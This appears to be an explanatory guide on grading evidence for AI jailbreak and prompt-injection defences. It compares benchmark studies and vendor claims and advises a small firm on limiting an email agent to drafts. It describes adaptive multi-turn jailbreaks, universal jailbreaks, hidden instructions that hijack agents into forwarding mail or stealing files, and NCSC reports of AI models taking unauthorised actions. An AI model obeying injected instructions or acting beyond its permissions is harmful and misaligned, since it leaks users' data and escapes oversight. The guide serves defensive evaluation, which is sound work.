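With about 97 conversations per model, the smaller differences between models could be due to chance. The margin of error around Claude Opus 4.5's 11.16% would be about three percentage points if every attempt were independent, and about six if attempts in the same conversation always succeeded or failed together. Eight models scored between 7.89% and 16.20%, and their order could easily change in another run. The gap between these eight and Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4.1 Fast is too large to be due to chance.

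Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them, and they give no error rate for the judging. They also tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would have. An average over such varied requests is also hard to interpret. Across the 15 models, 3.70% of multi-turn attacks involving bomb threats succeeded, compared with 48% of those involving branded content, which many buyers would care about much less.

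Cisco's Amy Chang told Help Net Security that buyers should ask how a model holds up against attackers who adapt over several turns. That is good advice, even though Cisco gains from alarming results. SC Media reports that Cisco also concluded that protection has to move outside the model, to measures such as guardrails and monitoring. Cisco offers such a product, AI Defense. The study is evidence that models need additional protection, but it didn't test any guardrails, so it doesn't show whether they provide it.

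A security firm could also misuse these figures to accuse a developer of misleading its customers. Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 16.20% of the time, whereas Anthropic's system card lists a 0% attack success rate for the same model in one coding environment. Both figures can be right, because Cisco measured jailbreaks against a model with no product around it, and Anthropic measured prompt injection against a coding agent. To contradict the 0%, a critic would have to get the same version to obey hidden instructions in a similar coding environment, with the same settings and safeguards. Showing that Anthropic's rate was wrong would also require a comparable set of attacks, and preferably a second team that got the same result.

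### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, released version 1.0 of its jailbreak test in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) has contributors from universities and from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The paper has no funding statement, and two of the models it covers are Google's.

The researchers tested eight open-weight models, partly because the terms of service for closed models may forbid such tests. They sent each model 264 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of harm, first in plain form and then altered with known attacks. Each attack was a single message, and none adapted to the model. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Comparing the two rates separates the effect of the attacks from the models' tendency to answer the plain requests, which the second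 rate alone would not do.

The three smaller models got worse by about 21 points on average. But three of the five larger ones, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. They may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the altered requests, or the judge may have misread their responses. The researchers don't know which.

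The judge is the benchmark's main weakness. On 859 human-labelled responses, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At that rate, it would flag 37.9% of responses across the benchmark even if all of them were safe, but it flagged only 18.65% under attack. The labelled set must therefore have been much harder to judge than the benchmark as a whole, so nobody can use its error rates to correct the results.

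Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise, and cite the error rate as one reason for not publishing each model's results by kind of harm. They deserve credit for publishing such an unflattering error rate. They keep the attacks secret so that developers can't train against them. Authorised reviewers can see the evidence, but other researchers can't simply repeat the benchmark.

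### Why the rankings differ

No model appears in more than one of these three studies, so at most one can compare how each company's models did. The studies also measured different things:

| | Timm and colleagues | Conley and Chang | Maple and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Closed | Closed | Open-weight |
| Harmful requests | Weapons, explosives and hacking | A broad mix, including profanity | 11 kinds of harm |
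| Attacks | Fixed | Fixed in one test, adapting in the other | Fixed |
| Score | Number of universal jailbreaks | Share of attempts that succeeded | Rise in unsafe responses |
| Successful attacks the judge missed | 23.6% | Not given | 16.4% |
| Failed attacks it counted as successes | 2.3% | Not given | 37.9% |

The choice of score alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each face 1,000 attacks. Every attack works on half of the requests to the first model, so its average attack success rate is 50%, but it has no universal jailbreaks. One attack works on 80% of the requests to the second model and the others never work, so its average is only 0.08%, but it has one universal jailbreak. The first model would rank higher on FAR.AI's measure and the second on Cisco's.

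Results also depend on which requests a test uses. FAR.AI's test includes the two areas on which developers have worked hardest, biological weapons and hacking. A developer that protects those areas carefully but is relaxed about profanity would do well in FAR.AI's test and worse in Cisco's, and many customers would be happy with that.

Some results still recur across tests. Anthropic's models did well and xAI's did badly in both FAR.AI's and Cisco's tests. F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Claude Fable 5 entered the security vendor's ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. Agreement on the best and worst models between a nonprofit and a vendor with different methods is better evidence than either ranking alone.

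Outside tests agree less about OpenAI. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) placed it well down the list when it entered the ranking. Both results could occur if many attacks work on the model some of the time but none works reliably.

A common scale might help, and in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed one for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It rates a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works, and how easy it is to find and use. FAR.AI's count, by comparison, doesn't depend on whether the model's harmful answers were accurate. The scale is still a draft, and the Forum advises against relying on it yet, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

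### Prompt injection in December 2026

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker is more relevant to an inbox agent because its tests include prompt injection. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers compromising them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable, at 94.3%.

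Google ranked near the bottom for resisting jailbreaks in July and at the top for resisting prompt injection in December. Its models changed between the tests, so part of the difference may be real improvement. But a model that ignores instructions in an email can still comply with harmful requests from its user. FAR.AI's jailbreak ranking is therefore the wrong test for choosing an inbox agent.

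Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It is also releasing 12 new benchmarks that it developed with Nvidia. Nvidia's model did worst, so there is no sign that the partnership softened this result.

These rates still understate the office manager's risk, because her attacker can send a hundred messages rather than 15. She also can't use the tracker to measure progress since the summer. In July, Gray Swan reported a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 tries, which is lower than the December leader's rate. Either the attacks changed or the tracker doesn't include that model.

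### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are programs that screen what a user sends to a model and what the model sends back. Anthropic trained them using a written "constitution" of what is and isn't allowed. The title of its 2025 paper describes them as "defending against universal jailbreaks across thousands of hours of red teaming", meaning deliberate attacks by testers. That is more precise than most vendor claims. To refute it, an attack would have to work on most forbidden questions, not just one.

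In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies said his team had worked with Anthropic on the classifiers and had found, reported and helped fix a number of attacks. He was speaking about universal jailbreaks, so some of these attacks probably counted against the claim. His team had also jailbroken every leading model it tested, though he said this had become much harder.

Anthropic started using the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and has since revised them. Researchers described a newer version, Constitutional Classifiers++, in 2026. Timm and colleagues cite that work when they recommend monitoring a model's internal activity, which they say is often harder to evade than a text-only filter. They attribute the strong results of Anthropic and OpenAI to more than a year of work on several layers of protection, and call the present safeguards "still imperfect" but much more robust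 than earlier ones.

FAR.AI's result of zero for Claude Fable 5 is consistent with Anthropic's original claim, at least for fixed attacks. But FAR.AI tested the whole system, so it couldn't tell how much of the protection came from the classifiers and how much from the model's own training. To find out, someone would have to repeat the test with the classifiers turned off, which outsiders can't do without Anthropic's help.

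In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed controls on Claude Fable 5 because of a narrow jailbreak that the claim didn't cover, and the model was unavailable until 1 July. F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* reports that Anthropic complied but objected that every deployed model is open to jailbreaks of this kind. Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier that redirects suspicious requests about hacking to Claude Opus 4.8. It reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of tests, and admits that it also flags some legitimate coding requests. The 99% figure is a static test result, because it covers only one technique that Anthropic already knew about.

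FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks after the model returned, so the result of zero for hacking applies to the repaired system. Opus 4.8 may have answered some of the requests.

The part of the claim that has held up best is that the classifiers make universal jailbreaks much harder to find. Davies's experience is a good reason not to believe that the classifiers make such jailbreaks impossible. The office manager can't count on them to protect her inbox, because Anthropic built them to stop jailbreaks, not prompt injection.

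### Tests of protection products

If the office manager wants a separate filter, she needs tests of filters rather than models. In March 2026 the testing laboratory SecureIQLab (2026) announced a plan to test AI security products from up to 20 vendors, which it called the first independent method for doing so. That overstates the plan's novelty, since Nasr and colleagues had already broken Google's Model Armor, but a standard comparison of many commercial products would still be useful.

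The plan has 32 scenarios. Eight cover a model's inputs, including prompt injection, 13 cover its outputs, including agents that exceed their authority, and three cover the documents it retrieves. In the other eight, the laboratory checks whether the product wrongly blocks harmless material, such as quotations of malicious text and messages in several languages.

SecureIQLab also lowers a product's score if it blocks an attack without alerting anyone. This makes sense for a small firm, because an attacker whose first message fails will probably send another, and the office manager would want to be alerted after the first.

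The laboratory says that it pays for the tests itself and that no vendor influences the method or results. It planned to begin active testing on 18 May and, from 22 June, to let vendors dispute findings. It aimed to publish a report on each vendor and a comparison before the Black Hat security conference in August. A dispute period is reasonable if the laboratory corrects only factual errors, but readers should check whether it lets vendors fix their products and retake the tests.

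In its announcement, SecureIQLab doesn't say how many attacks each scenario contains or whether testers may adapt them to each product. Those details matter more than the number of scenarios, because a high score on a static test would show only that a product stops familiar attacks. The office manager could ask any filter vendor whether it took part, which version the laboratory tested, and how many harmless messages that version blocked.

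## How should a practitioner grade the evidence for a mitigation?

A practitioner should grade the evidence for one exactly worded claim at a time, then work out what would happen if the claim were false. The second step often settles the decision, because limiting what an agent can do is usually easier than showing that nobody will fool it. No standards body has endorsed this procedure, which combines Herley's argument about unfalsifiable claims, Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions for comparing attack success rates, and the record of defences that failed when outsiders attacked them.

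Suppose the office manager has found an email agent she likes, which reads the shared inbox and writes and sends replies. A small software firm built it on Claude Opus 4.8, which the firm pays to use through Anthropic's programming interface. The agent's sales page says that prompt injection succeeds only 0.5% of the time, but that is Anthropic's figure for its own browser products, which have safeguards this agent lacks. The agent will stay on Opus 4.8 until the firm switches it to a newer model.

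### The procedure, step by step

1. State the claim exactly. "Prompt injection succeeds 0.5% of the time" leaves out nearly everything a second tester would need. A fuller version is: "Professional testers made ten tries in each of 129 web environments, adapting as they went, and hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in 0.5% of tries when it had extended reasoning and the full safeguards of Anthropic's browser products." If the office manager can't fill in such details from what the vendor has published, she should ask for them.

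2. Match the version, surface and configuration to the planned use. Her agent matches the claim only in the model it runs. VentureBeat advises buyers to treat a surface with no published rate as untested, and to get written confirmation of which figure applies to their integration.

3. Grade the tester's strength and independence separately. Strength depends on whether the attackers knew about the defence, could adapt to it and had enough tries, and on how reliably the judge scored the results. Independence depends on who paid, who chose the attacks and who could hold back the report. Anthropic's browser test was fairly strong, but Anthropic ran it and decided what to publish.

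4. Look for replication. A second team has to attack the same version on the same surface with comparable attacks. Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.8 on its general benchmark are useful related evidence, but they don't repeat the browser test.

5. Check the cost in false alarms and lost usefulness. The office manager can replay last week's mail through a test copy of the agent, with the filter on and then off, and count the harmless messages it blocks and the replies it gets wrong.

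6. Set a date or event that triggers a fresh review. A new model, tool, permission or filter setting should trigger one, and so should a published attack on the product. Opus 5 came out about two months after the Opus 4.8 system card, so a yearly review alone would miss a lot.

Step 2 removes more claims than any other. The office manager can't use the browser's 0.5% as even a rough guide to email, and the same system card's coding figures show why. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt by an automated attacker without safeguards in place succeeded 7.03% of the time in a coding environment, compared with 31.5% in the browser. With safeguards, the coding rate was the higher of the two, at 2.09%, about four times the browser's 0.5%. The attackers differed as well as the surfaces, so nobody could have worked out either coding figure from the browser test.

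### Five grades of evidence

A practitioner can grade each piece of evidence by its source once she has stated the claim and matched it to her own use.

| Grade | What the reader has | In the email agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assertion only | A statement, or a number without the details needed to repeat the test | The sales page's 0.5% |
| 2. Measured by the vendor | A rate, with the attacks, tries, version, settings and judge | Anthropic's browser test, for Anthropic's browser products |
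| 3. Tested by an outsider | A test that someone outside the vendor designed and may report freely | Nothing for this agent |
| 4. Replicated | A compatible result from a second team, independent of the first, for the same claim | Nothing |
| 5. Confirmed in the reader's own system | A test of the reader's own configuration | Whatever the firm tests itself |

If a claim doesn't match the reader's planned use, it drops to grade 1 for that reader, whatever grade it had for the original product. This is why the same 0.5% appears twice in the table. Anthropic has decent evidence for its browser products, but the small software firm is applying the figure to a different use.

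The grades apply to single claims, unlike the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits of a whole developer. A reader also doesn't have to collect the grades in order. If the vendor says that an administrator can stop the agent from sending mail, the office manager can change the setting, ask the agent to send something and have grade 5 evidence within a few minutes, even if no outsider has tested it.

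A higher grade doesn't always mean better evidence, because the grade doesn't measure how hard the testers tried. The office manager should therefore write the strength of the testing next to the grade, as in "grade 2, strong" or "grade 5, weak".

### Why a weak outside test can be worth less than a strong vendor test

A test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, shows how much the strength of an attack matters. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, describes using the AgentDojo benchmark to test an agent that ran on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and testers from the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the benchmark's office tasks and tried them on others. The best of these succeeded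 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the benchmark's three other environments.

The model is long out of date, but the comparison is still useful because only the attack changed. If CAISI had tested only the existing attacks, a government body with nothing to sell would have reported a hijacking rate of 11% for an agent that a determined attacker could hijack four times out of five. A vendor that ran the stronger attack and published the result would have given buyers a much better idea of the risk.

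Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the office manager thinks a filter has a 10% chance of being good, meaning that it would hold up against a skilled attacker. An outside laboratory tries a list of old attacks, which a good filter would pass 95% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time. If the filter passes, its chance of being good rises only to about 12%. The vendor hires professionals who adapt their attacks to the filter. A good filter would pass their test 70% of the time and a bad one 10%, so a pass would raise the chance from 10% to about 44%.

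She may reasonably suspect the vendor of reporting some failures as passes. If it would do so for a third of them, its reported pass raises the chance to only about 18%, which is still more than the outside laboratory's result did. The vendor would have to misreport about three quarters of its failures before its result was no stronger as evidence than the laboratory's. So independence matters a lot when two tests are similarly strong, but it can't make up for a test whose attacks almost any filter would stop.

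### What the firm's own 300 attempts show

VentureBeat recommends that buyers test an agent themselves and set a pass threshold before they see the results. The office manager asks a colleague to write 300 messages containing harmless hidden instructions, then sends them to a copy of the agent with a test inbox. The copy obeys none of the instructions.

For attacks of that kind, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1% if the attempts were independent, but it could be nearly 10% if the colleague wrote 30 messages and sent each one ten times. If only 100 of the 300 attempts were aimed at making the agent forward confidential mail, the bound for that goal is about 3%. This is why CAISI recommends reporting results separately for each goal. In one part of its test, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing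 files and demanding a ransom.

A clean result also doesn't confirm the vendor's figure. If the true rate were 0.5%, the firm would still see no successes in 300 independent attempts about 22% of the time. It doesn't show that the missing safeguards are unimportant either, since the 31.5% came from professionals, and a colleague testing for an afternoon is a much weaker attacker. The firm's grade 5 evidence is therefore weak.

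Suppose somebody sends the firm 10,000 hostile messages in a month. That is more mail than the firm normally gets, but a program could write and send it cheaply. At a rate of 1%, about 100 of the messages would succeed. If only one hostile message arrived each month, the same rate would mean about one success every eight years. The attacker decides how many messages to send, and the office manager can't know the number in advance.

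She could try to lower the bound by testing more. To be confident that no more than one message in 10,000 would succeed, she would need about 30,000 attempts with no successes. At the marketplace-scam study's price per conversation, the model fees would be only about $450. But no one at a firm of forty people could write 30,000 distinct attacks, and even if none succeeded, the result would apply only to attacks like the ones they thought of.

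### What approval changes, and what it costs

Alternatively, the agent can save drafts for a person to send. The office manager sets this limit in the firm's email system, so it doesn't depend on the agent asking first. If the agent has no other way to send information out, such as web access, no message can leave until somebody has approved it, whether the attack success rate is 0.5%, 1% or 31.5%.

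In the month with 10,000 hostile messages, the agent might still write up to 100 bad drafts. If staff approve one in 20 of those by mistake, up to five would be sent. To get the same limit by testing alone, the practitioner would need to bound the failure rate at 0.05%, which takes about 6,000 test attempts without a bad draft.

A better score wouldn't change her decision in the same way. Even if the seller added Anthropic's safeguards and matched the browser's 0.5% on email, the flood would produce about 50 successful attacks instead of up to 100. At 0.1% it would produce ten, and any one of them could leak the client list. In all three cases, she would refuse to let the agent send mail unattended. If each email needed approval before it was sent, she could accept the agent at 1%, and the score would mostly determine how many bad drafts her staff had to delete.

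The one-in-20 figure is an assumption, and probably optimistic for the cleverest attacks, because a message that misleads a model by looking like ordinary business may mislead a person for the same reason. The office manager can measure the actual rate by planting harmless bad drafts among the real ones. If staff miss one out of 20, the true rate could still be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%, so she would need to keep testing for some months.

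Approval also takes time. Suppose the agent writes 100 replies a day and each takes 20 seconds to check. That adds up to 33 minutes a day, or about 12 hours over 22 working days, which costs about £240 a month at £20 an hour. A customer who writes in the evening also has to wait until morning. Staff still save about four and a half hours a day if they would otherwise spend three minutes writing each reply. Firms may forget to plan for this kind of work. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the software-security company Checkmarx calls controlling and monitoring agents like human users "the part nobody budgets for".

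Having staff check everything isn't always worth the money. If one hostile message arrives a month and 1% succeed, spending £240 a month on checks guards against a hijacking that would happen about once in eight years. On that basis alone, the checks would pay for themselves only if a hijacked email cost the firm roughly £25,000, although staff would also catch the agent's ordinary mistakes.

A cheaper option is to require approval only for messages that have attachments or go to someone the firm has never written to before. If ten replies a day need approval, checking them takes about three minutes a day and costs about £24 a month, and staff are more likely to read ten drafts carefully than 100. Ordinary software has to apply the rule, and it must count a stranger who has just written in as a new recipient, or the agent could answer an attacker without approval. The rule doesn't protect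 against a criminal who has taken over a regular supplier's account, so it suits a firm that can tolerate an occasional bad message to someone it already knows. For the first few months, while the office manager is still learning how the agent behaves, checking every draft seems better.

### How official advice compares

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached much the same conclusion about limits in December 2025. David C, its technical director for platforms research, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A confused deputy is a program that someone without authority tricks into using its authority for them. David C concludes that if a system can't tolerate the risk left after every precaution, it may be a bad use for a language model.

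No grade of evidence, not even the fifth, justifies giving an agent authority if the firm couldn't recover from its misuse. If one wrong payment would bankrupt the firm, the agent shouldn't be able to make payments.

David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't send mail from the firm's account, so an agent reading a stranger's message shouldn't be able to either. The drafts-only arrangement follows this rule quite closely, but a strict version would also stop the agent from reading the firm's other mail, since a stranger normally can't.

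He tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer vendors who understand how their product reduces it. He adds that attackers will probably need several tries to refine an attack, so failed attempts to use a tool can be an early warning. This works well with a drafts-only agent, which has no permission to send anything. Every attempt to send is a sign that something has gone wrong, and the office manager can ask for an alert when it happens.

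CAISI's advice on measurement agrees closely with steps 2 and 3. Its staff recommend adapting attacks to the system, reporting results separately for each goal and repeating attempts. When they tried the same five goals 25 times each, the average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80%. They also had to fix several bugs in AgentDojo's standard scenarios, which is a reason to ask which version of a benchmark a vendor used. A year after first releasing this work, CAISI (2026) was still asking the public for ways to measure and improve agent security.

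Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK are more pessimistic in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, May 2026). They write that existing tests can be sensitive to small changes in wording, vary by scenario and only partly reflect real conditions, so gaps in the tests can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". If they are right, a buyer should treat even strong evidence at grades 3 and 4 as provisional.

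The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Handling a shared inbox full of invoices and customers' details may be neither, and a strict reader would keep the agent out of it. The office manager could start with a separate address for general enquiries, where a leak would do less harm. The agencies recommend this gradual approach, with more access only as results justify it and a way to reverse the change. They also say that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. They suggest sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Sending an email, for example, is usually harder to undo than saving a draft.

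The guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices but doesn't rank them by how much they help, which is Herley's complaint about security advice in general. It also recommends human approval for high-impact actions without any figures on how often reviewers catch a bad one or how long they take. By the standard applied to vendors, this recommendation is an assertion. The agencies have no product to sell, and their reasoning is good, but a firm still has to measure for itself how much of reviewers' time approval takes.

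The NCSC has since issued more advice. *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that in May it told organisations an agent isn't ready for deployment if they can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. On 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, it published interim advice. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that this advice warned against relying solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. The NCSC also wants each agent to have a named person responsible for it and its own identity and credentials, which should ideally be short-lived. It says organisations should be able to halt an agent immediately and should regularly reconsider how much autonomy it has. Formal guidance will eventually replace this advice, and its publication would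 be a good time for a fresh review.

That month Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that relying on detection after an incident would not be enough. For the inbox, this is a reason to check drafts before they are sent rather than read the sent folder on Friday.

According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC recommends estimating the risk of each action in cyber defence and automating the least risky first. The least risky actions are often those in which the software advises a person without changing anything itself. For email, the equivalent is an agent that only writes drafts.

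The official advice supports the decision about approval more strongly than any particular test score. It mostly leaves each organisation to decide what failure rate it can tolerate. The office manager has to set that rate before she looks at the vendor's number, or she will be tempted to accept whatever it is.

### What a small team without testers can do

A team with nobody to run a proper test should begin with permissions, because they take the least skill to set and their effect is the easiest to check. An office manager can give the agent its own account, remove its ability to send, pay and delete, and keep it out of folders it doesn't need. She can then try each forbidden action once. This might take an hour, and she then has to rely on fewer vendor claims.

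The practitioner can grade the remaining claims from documents. For most products, nearly all of these claims will probably be grade 1, which is useful to know before anyone argues about whether 0.5% is low enough.

A small test is still better than none. If a colleague writes 30 different harmless injections and the agent obeys none, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 10%, which is far too high for unattended sending. But the test would probably expose a very bad product, because an agent that obeys one such message in ten would fail at least once in 30 independent tries about 96% of the time. The firm should keep the messages and send them again whenever the vendor changes the model. If the agent starts to obey one it used to ignore, something has got worse. Starting to ignore one is weaker evidence of improvement, since the vendor may have trained against similar messages.

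CAISI has publicly released its improved version of AgentDojo. A freelance programmer could probably adapt it to a simple email agent, though its attacks are public, so a vendor could have prepared for them. Several customers of the same vendor could also share the cost of one good tester, who would need to check each customer's settings but wouldn't have to start over for each one.

When hiring a tester, the firm can look for the new accreditation from CREST, a non-profit body for the security industry. According to Professional Security, the accreditation sets requirements for companies that test AI systems and includes an independent assessment of their abilities. It is evidence of the tester's competence, but the firm still needs to agree with the tester on the attacks, the number of tries and the settings.

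Somebody also has to be able to switch the agent off, even when the office manager is on holiday. They should practise this once and check that it ends the agent's access to the inbox.

### Questions to put to a vendor

The office manager should send these questions before she buys, and ask for the answers in writing:

- What exactly do you claim about prompt injection for the product we would be buying, when it reads email with its default settings?
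- Did you measure your published rate on this product, on another product or on the model alone, and which safeguards were on?
- Which model does the product use now, and will you tell us before you change it?
- Who attacked it, what did they know about the defence, and could they change their approach after a failure?
- How many scenarios did they try, how many times each, and in how many did at least one attack succeed?
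- Who or what decided whether an attack had worked, and how often was that judge wrong?
- Who outside your company has tested this version, who paid them, and could you have delayed or changed their report?
- Has a second team repeated the result?
- How many harmless messages does the defence block, and how many ordinary tasks does the agent complete with it on and off?
- Which actions can we block with ordinary software, without relying on the model to refuse?
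- What will your logs show us, and how do we stop the agent at once?
- Did any result get worse in the latest version, and which kinds of attack still succeed?
- May we test the product ourselves and share what we find with other customers?

VentureBeat suggests turning two of these into contract terms that require the vendor to confirm that it tested against attackers who adapt and that someone outside the company tried to break the product. A firm this small may not be able to negotiate a contract, but an email from the vendor addressing the same points would still give her written answers to hold it to.

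The small software firm probably won't be able to answer all of these questions, because it rents the model and may never have tested the agent. If the firm says so, the office manager knows the claim is at grade 1, and she can still buy the agent if it works with an account that can only save drafts. If the firm repeats the 0.5% figure after she has asked which product the number came from, she has good reason to doubt its other answers too.
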